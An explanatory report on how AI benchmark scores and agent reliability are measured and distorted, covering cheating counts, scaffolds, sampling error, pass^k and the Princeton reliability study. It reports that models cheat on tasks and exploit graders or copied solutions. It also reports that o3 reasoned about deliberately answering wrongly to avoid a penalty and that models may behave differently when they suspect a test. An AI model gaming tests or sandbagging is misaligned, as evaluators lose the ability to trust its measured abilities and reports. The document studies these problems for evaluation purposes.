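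The way cheating is counted can change a score more than twentyfold. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the runs with cheating, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of these figures robust, according to Notes from the Circus. Counting cheating as failure is probably too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the runs is too generous if the model cheats mostly on tasks it could not otherwise solve.

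Cheating threatens the claim of steady growth more than a fixed set of errors in the answer keys does, because finding a loophole takes skill, and newer models may be better at it. If so, cheating inflates scores more with each generation. Reading the agents' logs can catch much of this, but nobody can read every step of a long run, and Kirgis and colleagues rely partly on language models to read the logs.

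A model may also recognise that it is taking a test and behave differently. Kirgis and colleagues quote a case in which o3 reasoned that scoring too well in physics would bring a penalty, so it should answer incorrectly on purpose. In another, it considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Deliberate underperformance makes a model's ability score too low. If a model follows rules more carefully when it suspects a test, its score for following them would be too high. A few examples can't show how often models do either, and a pass rate alone would not reveal the behaviour.

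### The same model under different conditions

Evaluators often run the same benchmark with different prompts and settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Each package worded the instructions differently, and the default temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1.

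When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on a 198-question test, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder attributed this range to the configuration, but Epoch AI found that the differences were not statistically significant. With 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of three points, and repeated runs of a single setup varied by about as much. On a simple test like this one, the prompt and settings have little effect on a modern reasoning model.

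The scaffold matters much more. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A more extreme example is GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning.

Whether a scaffold's effect on a score is an artefact depends on what the score is for. Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models, and the leading commercial products to find out what is currently possible. With a weak scaffold, a model scores lower than it could. If developers improve their scaffolds with each release, some of the rise in scores comes from ordinary software, so the trend overstates how much the models have improved, but not how much the products people use have improved.

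Scores for open-weight models also depend on which company hosts the model, because some host it badly. The Decoder reports from Epoch AI's charts that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Requests failed, answers arrived empty or cut short, and some providers allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't do for the scores it publishes. The range therefore shows how bad a careless evaluation can get, but it is weak evidence about typical published results.

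Provider faults nearly always lower scores. Epoch AI found more of them with GLM-4.6 than with older models such as Qwen3, so the first independent scores for a new open-weight model may be too low. That could make commercial models' lead look larger than it is.

Developers also change their own methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* lists the changes Anthropic made to how it ran SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks. It tested Claude 4 on all 500 with reasoning turned off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials, and for Opus 4.7 it averaged five trials at maximum effort. OpenAI ran only 477 tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of technical problems.

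Leaving out a few tasks makes little difference. If a model scored 70% on 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its full score would be 66.8%. Turning on reasoning could matter far more, and plotting these scores on one line would wrongly credit its effect to the newer model. More reasoning does improve answers, but that is a different kind of progress from a model that does better with the same amount of reasoning.

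### Sampling error and selective reporting

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of the score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about plus or minus 3.5 points. Averaging many runs removes the noise from a model's randomness, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

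Comparing two models adds a complication, because they usually answer the same questions. If their scores have equal standard errors and their results on individual questions have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = SE\,\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Sampling error makes benchmark scores less precise but does not by itself bias them. If two models each score about 80% on the same 500 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5 points if their results are uncorrelated and 3.5 points if their correlation is 0.5. A two-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better in either case. Yet *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers it reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

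Picking the best of several results inflates the reported score. LMArena is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *State of Benchmarks* reports that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on LMArena before announcing the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised this kind of private testing because it allows a company to publish only its best result.

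Suppose that the 27 variants are equally good, so their scores differ only by chance. Measure each score's error in standard errors and assume that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below x, and φ(x) the height of the curve at x. The best variant has an error of x if one of the 27 lands there and the other 26 land below it, so its expected error is

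$$E[\max] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 27\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{26}\,dx \approx 2.0$$

The winner's score is therefore expected to be two standard errors too high, even though no single score is biased. A single variant would score that much too high only about 2% of the time, but with 27 variants there is a 46% chance that at least one does. If the variants took a 500-question test instead and scored about 80%, the winner's score would be around 3.6 points too high.

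That is close to an upper limit for 27 variants. On a fixed test, all the variants answer the same questions, so their random errors overlap and picking the best one inflates the score less. If some variants really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is real. The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.2 standard errors for five variants to 2.5 for a hundred. A company can remove it by testing the winner again on new questions or with new votes and reporting only the second result. If companies select about as heavily in each generation of models, selection raises every generation's scores by a similar amount and barely affects the trend.

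Companies can also choose which benchmarks to mention. *State of Benchmarks* notes that OpenAI gave a SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.2 but left the benchmark out of the announcement of GPT-5.2-Codex, a version built for programming. The omission doesn't show that the score was bad, but readers who see only the chosen benchmarks will tend to get too favourable a picture. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail containing the known flaws, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. That would help with flawed tasks and contamination, but it would not reveal how many variants a company tried privately unless the leaderboard recorded those too.

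### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure. If a test of "reasoning" mostly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions, its results may be perfectly repeatable but weak evidence about reasoning. Poor validity doesn't raise or lower the score, but it leads people to conclude too much from it.

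Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured what it claimed to. Borrowing questions from other tests can also limit what a benchmark measures. Students take the AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

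The review is good evidence about how researchers make benchmarks, but weaker evidence that the scores are misleading. A benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. The review also gives obscure and famous benchmarks equal weight, and includes nothing published after 2024. When two experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank the models more alike than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Often, though, rankings on tests of different abilities agreed about as well as rankings on tests of the same ability. Safety tests with the same label often ranked models quite differently. One part of BBQ, a test of social bias,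 ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

The result for abilities may partly reflect the choice of models, which ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. Larger models are better at almost everything, so even distinct abilities can be strongly correlated across this range, just as height and vocabulary are among pupils aged five to eighteen because both increase with age. Comparing models of similar size might separate the abilities better.

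This partly supports the claim of steady growth, because if different tests rank models similarly, an index like the ECI loses less by combining them. But the index then measures general performance on tests, and it is hard to say what that includes. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares supposedly general benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to show everything in the world, but whose last door leads outside. A finite set of tasks can't represent every ability, even if it ranks models well on the tasks it contains.

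### Can rankings survive bad scores?

Quanta Magazine quotes Moritz Hardt as calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He replies to much of this criticism by arguing that rankings can be sound even when absolute scores are not. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows which of two people is heavier.

The physics audit is a good test of the argument. The table shows six models' scores before and after Ansari and colleagues made their corrections.

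| Model | HLE physics (%) | CMT-Benchmark (%) | CritPt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.3 → 78.7 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 32.3 → 87.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 28.6 → 78.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.0 → 72.8 | 61.5 → 84.2 | 23.4 → 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.0 → 64.9 | 50.5 → 78.1 | 17.7 → 54.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 31.8 → 51.1 | 45.0 → 60.7 | 15.4 → 40.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.3 → 38.8 | 27.5 → 54.6 | 5.4 → 28.2 |

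Correcting the benchmarks raised the top three models' scores by between 23 and 55 points but hardly changed the order. On CritPt the order stayed the same, although the original scores were less than half the corrected ones. On HLE the correction only separated two models that had been tied. On CMT-Benchmark the top three changed places, but with 50 questions their original differences were small enough to be due to chance. The HLE comparison may favour GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat, because the physicists used its failures to choose which questions to review.

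Corrections to PHYBench changed the ranking of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led with 46.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 26.5%. After the corrections, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol narrowly first. The original grader had rejected correct formulas because of how the models wrote them, and this evidently lowered some models' scores more than others.

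Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of programming agents in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the company replaced it with a different test, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro but at least 64 on the other tests in the index. The new test also contains different tasks, so removing the loophole doesn't fully explain the change in order. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites an audit of tests of writing database queries, in which correcting the questions and answers changed the ranking of methods.

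The formula for broken tasks shows when Hardt's argument works. For models 1 and 2, the difference in score is

$$(1-e)(a_1 - a_2) + e\,(g_1 - g_2)$$

If two models do equally well on the broken tasks, the errors shrink the gap between them but leave their order correct. A true lead of 10 points, for example, looks like 7 when 30% of the tasks are broken. The order can reverse if one model does better on the broken tasks because it exploits the grader, remembers the answers or happens to write formulas in the style the grader expects. Wrong answer keys and vague questions usually affect models about equally, while cheating, contamination and differences in scaffolds usually affect some models more than others.

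A sound ranking can show that each new model is better than the last, but not by how much. The order is enough for a developer choosing between two designs, which explains how flawed benchmarks could still drive progress. Claims of steady growth depend on the size of the improvements, so they also require the errors in the scores to stay about the same from one generation of models to the next.

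## Why does an agent that can do a task fail it on the next run?

Even a correctly graded benchmark score is an average. An agent can pass a task and then fail it when someone starts it again with the same instructions. Researchers use two measures to describe this. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

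$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on every attempt. Its pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%, but its pass^5 is 0.8⁵ = 33%. Another agent always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. It has the same average success rate, but its pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80%.

Pass@k matters most to users who can tell which attempt succeeded. A mathematician can ask for five proofs and use a computer to check which is correct. An airline whose agent issues refunds needs a high pass^k, because each customer's request gets one attempt and a wrong refund may go unnoticed.

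Real agents fall between these two examples. For a whole benchmark, pass^k is an average over tasks. If the average success rate is p̄, pass^k is lowest, at p̄ᵏ, when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and highest, at p̄, when the agent always passes or always fails each task. In *2d-fet-bench* (2026), a test of designing transistors on thin flakes of material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 62.3% of its attempts. It solved 43.8% of the 128 tasks on all five runs, far more than the 9% expected if all tasks had been equally hard for it. It failed 25 tasks on every run, and its results varied on the other 47.

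Estimating these measures from a few runs takes some care. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the standard estimate of pass@k, which averages over every possible group of k runs. If C of N runs succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k \approx \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

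If an agent succeeds in three of five runs, only one of the ten possible groups of three runs is all successes, so the estimate of pass^3, the chance that three runs all succeed, is 10%. Cubing the 60% success rate would give 22%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

### Repeated runs on recent models

Several groups ran the models of autumn 2026 repeatedly on the same tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 45 auditing tasks, such as checking a company's recorded sales against invoices and shipping records. Each task had about ten checks, and a run passed only if it met all of them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 100 programming tasks that engineers had written for the test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used 17 tasks that involved writing code for engineering simulations. The table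 counts only runs that earned full credit.

| Test and number of attempts | Model | Success on one run (%) | At least one success (%) | Success every time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinancialAuditBench, 8 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 87 | 44 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 82 | 31 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 76 | 13 |
| | Kimi K3 | 29 | 58 | 0 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 44 | 18 |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE, 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | 47 | 9 |
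| | GPT-6 Astra | 23 | 36 | 15 |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | 9 | 25 | 1 |
| Scientific coding, 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87 | 94 | 79 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 82 | 94 | 69 |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed almost the same share of single runs on the auditing tasks, but Gemini passed eight of the 45 tasks every time, while Kimi had no task that it passed every time. Claude Opus 5.5's pass^k, the chance of passing a task on all k runs, levelled off, falling only from 50% for four runs to 44% for eight, so it almost never failed a large group of the tasks.

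These figures partly depend on the settings and the choice of tasks. Nearly all the models in the auditing test used a medium level of reasoning effort. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra to its maximum level, its success rate on a single run rose from 44% to 71%. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that current models found hard, so their low rates don't apply to ordinary programming. They also discarded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 of Claude Opus 5.5's, which probably made that model look somewhat better than it was. In the scientific coding test, the two models' single-run results differ by only four successes in 85 attempts, so their difference in consistency is weak evidence about which is steadier.

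A benchmark's total score can hide nearly all of this variation. On the programming tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's results for the same task varied more between runs than any other model's, yet its total score was the most stable, with a margin of only 0.4 points. Good and bad runs cancelled out across the 100 tasks, much as they do when researchers reword questions. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern in repeated runs from existing benchmarks. One agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

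But agents sometimes fail mainly because they can no longer do the task, rather than because they are inconsistent. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) added hazards to the environments in which agents worked, and the five best models' average pass rate fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. For all 13 models that made four attempts at each task, more of the loss came from tasks they now failed every time than from tasks they still sometimes solved. Treating four failures as inability somewhat exaggerates this share, because an agent with a 20% chance of success fails four times in a row 41% of the time. Still, repeated attempts would not have recovered most of the loss.

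### Why identical runs differ

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

A model given the same input twice may produce different text, even if it always picks the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculations. With ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's calculations involve billions of additions, and their order can depend on how the chips schedule the work and how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the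 model then continues from a different text.

A small change in what an agent does can lead to larger differences later in the run. Changing one word in a search query may return different web pages and lead the agent to use a different source. Web pages also change between runs, and in tests such as τ-bench a language model plays the customer, so the agent may receive different messages each time. Many recent reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so their runs also include the randomness of sampling.

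This explains how runs can diverge, but not why some tasks are so close to the edge between success and failure. De la Gueronniere (2026) argues in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* that the agent often has a specific misunderstanding that shows up on some runs and not others. De la Gueronniere built the test for Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations. The test ran 18 models on about 1,000 private office tasks, with a target of five runs per task. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on every run for 52% of the tasks.

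In about three-quarters of the cases where a GPT or Claude model passed a task on some runs and failed it at least twice, all the failures had the same wrong value in the same field. In one task, GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund on all five runs, but recorded it correctly as a full refund three times and incorrectly as a partial refund twice.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because when a field has only two possible values, all wrong answers are identical, whether they come from a fixed misunderstanding or from guessing. Models from rival companies often made the same mistakes, which could mean that they share a misunderstanding, that the policy was ambiguous, or that the answer key was wrong. De la Gueronniere acknowledges that ambiguity could be the cause, and points out that at least one run passed 97% of the tasks. But with 18 models and about five runs each, a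 run could occasionally match a wrong key by luck.

Repeating a task and taking a majority vote can reduce these errors, although De la Gueronniere concludes that it can't fix them. If an agent is right 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of five runs is right 94% of the time, even if every wrong run gives the same wrong answer. Voting lowers accuracy only when the agent is wrong more often than right. But five runs cost five times as much as one, and voting works much better for a refund label than for a long computer program, because two correct programs may look completely different.

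The test also compared successive versions of the same models. The newer version reliably solved 16% to 49% of the tasks on which the older one had been inconsistent, but only 1% to 7% of those the older one had failed every time. This is roughly what we would expect if an inconsistent agent is already close to solving the task. It also suggests that run-to-run variation on a given set of tasks can shrink quickly as models improve, while new variation appears on harder tasks they are only beginning to solve.

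### The Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, is the broadest study of whether reliability is improving. The final version, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires browsing the web, reading files and running code. Each also attempted the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after the researchers removed those with known errors.

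Every agent tried each task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used the results to calculate twelve measures in four groups.

| Dimension | Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated runs |
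| | Choice of actions | How often each type of action occurs on different runs |
| | Order of actions | The sequence of actions on different runs |
| | Resources | Cost, time and other resources on different runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with failing tools and with working ones |
| | Environment | Accuracy with changed and original data formats |
| | Wording | Accuracy with reworded and original instructions |
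| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence and result on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Runs with and without broken rules |
| | Harm | How serious the violations were |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

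As in the first version of the paper, reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that agents may find it easier to behave consistently with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web. Newer models broke fewer rules in τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

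### How the study measures consistency

The measure closest to pass^k is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share p̂ₜ of its runs at task t, and there are T tasks, then

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2\hat{p}_1-1)^2+(2\hat{p}_2-1)^2+\dots+(2\hat{p}_T-1)^2}{T}$$

The score equals twice the chance that two runs of a task have the same result, minus one. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, two runs have the same result 82% of the time, so the score is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. A success rate of 99% gives a score of 0.96, and a success rate of 50% gives 0.

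With only five runs, the measured score is slightly too high on average. If the true success rate is p and there are K runs, the expected score is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

An agent whose result is as random as a coin toss should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, and sometimes all five come out the same.

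The first version of the paper had a worse problem, because its formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed. Four successes out of five, which now score 0.36, counted the same as a near-even split. The researchers corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake. Outcome consistency in the tracker now ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. The researchers also closed several gaps that had let agents find GAIA's answers, including a file that contained the answer alongside the question. The overall finding stayed the same after these changes.

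An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this measure. The least accurate agent in the tracker succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency, almost as high as the agent ranked first for reliability, which scores 0.83. Most agents with accuracy between 40% and 70% score around 0.7, and the four most accurate agents have the four highest scores.

This affects one of the paper's best-known findings, that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. That may be true, but a weak model can also look consistent because it fails the same tasks every time. Comparing large and small models on tasks where both succeed equally often could separate the two explanations.

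The agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. The change in order matters to a company that has to audit what an agent did, but is otherwise harmless if the result is correct. Consistency in outcomes, in actions and in resource use each make up only one-ninth of the overall reliability score, so a company that cares mostly about getting the same result each time should look at outcome consistency on its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes assessing every measure separately, each with its own minimum.

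### Do agents know when they have failed?

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if its stated confidence showed users which results to check. This requires discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent is right, is not enough. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which tasks it got wrong.

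The study measures discrimination by pairing successes with failures and counting how often the success received the higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect discrimination would score 1. The 15 agents in the tracker score between 0.54 and 0.75. The most accurate one, which succeeds on 80% of tasks, is tied for the lowest score.

Calibration has clearly improved, and Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but stagnated on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the highest-confidence answers improved accuracy no more than choosing answers at random for most models. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better.

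The Brier score combines both abilities. If cᵢ is the agent's confidence on attempt i, from 0 to 1, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the study's version over n attempts is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

If an agent with average accuracy a always reported a confidence of a, it would score 1 − a(1 − a), which is 0.84 for an accuracy of 80%. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.81, so it would have done better by reporting 80% every time. Only three of the 15 agents scored higher than they would have by always reporting their average accuracy. The comparison is a little unfair because an agent's average isn't available to it in advance, although a company that has tested the agent would know it.

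The researchers got these figures by asking the agent, which is the only method open to most users of commercial models. A review of the preprint on PREreview objects that the wording of the question can influence the answer. The results show how well agents judge their own work, and a separate model that checks it might detect more failures.

### Faults, rewording and conversation

Most agents handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but rewording the instructions reduced some agents' accuracy considerably. The researchers call this counterintuitive, because tool failures seem more serious than changes in wording.

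In the test of failing tools, few faults reached the agent. The software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The chance that all three retries failed was 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5%, so only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent. In a task with 20 calls, the agent had roughly a one-in-three chance of seeing any fault. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle unreliable tools.

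The rewording test has the opposite problem, because it may have changed the tasks. GPT-4o wrote the new versions in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version names France and asks about Paris, which removes most of the puzzle. Other versions could have made a task harder by leaving out a detail. The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, where an agent has fewer ways to act on a misreading.

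Conversation creates similar difficulties, since users often give their instructions over several turns. An agent may guess a detail the user hasn't given yet and then stick to the guess. Bing Chat was an early public example. In long conversations in 2023, it kept repeating false claims after users had corrected it, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. That system is now very old, and the episode doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when it receives instructions in stages. Measuring that requires giving a model the same instructions both in one message and over several turns, and comparing the results.

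### Is reliability separate from accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton study, argues that capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is close to perfect, in reply to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Agents are far from that accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep making harder tests as models improve.

An agent with very high average accuracy must also score high on outcome consistency, but a less accurate agent need not. The minimum score for an agent with average accuracy a is (2a − 1)². That is 0.96 at 99% accuracy, which leaves hardly any room for inconsistency. At 80% accuracy, an agent could score anywhere from 0.36 to 1.

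The tracker's figures suggest that accuracy and reliability are more closely linked than the paper implies, with a correlation of about 0.92 across the 15 agents. Part of this correlation is built into the measures, because a more accurate agent can get a better Brier score without knowing any more about its own mistakes. The scale also makes progress look small. The agent that fails five tasks in six still scores 0.69 for overall reliability, and the top agent scores 0.87. That is a gain of only 0.18, but it cuts the distance from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

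The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks with one scaffold each, which can't represent everything agents do, and commercial products may include checks that catch some failures. With 26 τ-bench tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about eight points, so small differences between models there mean little. The newest model in the study is from May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The lack of progress on GAIA is harder to attribute to the scale, because accuracy rose on the same tasks.

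The autumn results support the narrower claim that accuracy alone doesn't determine consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores on ExpertCrowd-SWE's programming tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once and 9 every time, while GPT-6 Astra solved 36 at least once and 15 every time. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best would prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but someone who has to use the first attempt on these tasks would have more reason to choose GPT-6 Astra.

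## Do errors add up over long tasks?

An agent that has to get every step of a long task right faces the same arithmetic as one that has to pass the same task on every run. Yann LeCun has built a general argument against language models on it. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

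$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

LeCun concluded that this cannot be fixed without a major redesign. He was still calling these models "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land.

The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's task. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes 10 steps without a mistake 90% of the time, 100 steps 37% of the time, and 500 steps 0.7% of the time.

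The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on three assumptions set out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026). The error rate must be the same at every step, the errors must be independent, and a single error must ruin the result for good. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. The third assumption is plainly false for tokens, because a reasoning model can detect a mistake in what it has written and start again. It is harder to dismiss for an agent's actions, since some of those can't be undone.

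### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar idea to METR's time horizons. He assumed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. If the failure rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

An agent like this has a half-life, just as a radioactive atom does, and the half-life is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. To find the horizon for any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p and solve for t, which gives −ln(p)/λ. The unknown rate λ cancels out when we divide one horizon by another:

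$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32, \qquad \frac{T_{99}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.99}{\ln 0.5} \approx \frac{1}{69}$$

The ratios METR has measured are lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 for its fitted curves, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. Raising the odds of success from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%) then takes ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 halvings of task length, so the 80% horizon is about 0.20 of the 50% horizon.

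Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(λt)^k), in which the failure rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model, and mostly around 0.6. The table compares what the three curves imply.

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% one | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% one | 99% horizon if the 50% one is 10 hours |
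|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 0.32 | 1/69 | 9 minutes |
| METR's curve, average slope | 0.20 | 1/200 | 3 minutes |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 0.15 | 1/1,160 | 31 seconds |

The curves are fairly close around 50%, where most of the evidence is, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 17. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 1% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 99%. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain", and any claim about how long an agent can work at 99% reliability is an extrapolation.

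A falling failure rate could mean that agents recover from their mistakes, but it could also arise because some tasks are harder than others of the same length, as Ord mentions in his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate across all tasks would predict 25% for two-hour tasks, but the agent completes 41%, nearly all of them easy. The failure rate seems to fall over time even though it is constant within each task.

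GPT-5 always solved about a third of two-hour tasks and always failed another third, which fits this explanation. If it had a 50% chance of success on each run, it would be expected to succeed in all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks. So many failures on long tasks probably happen because the task contains something the agent can't do, rather than because small random slips add up.

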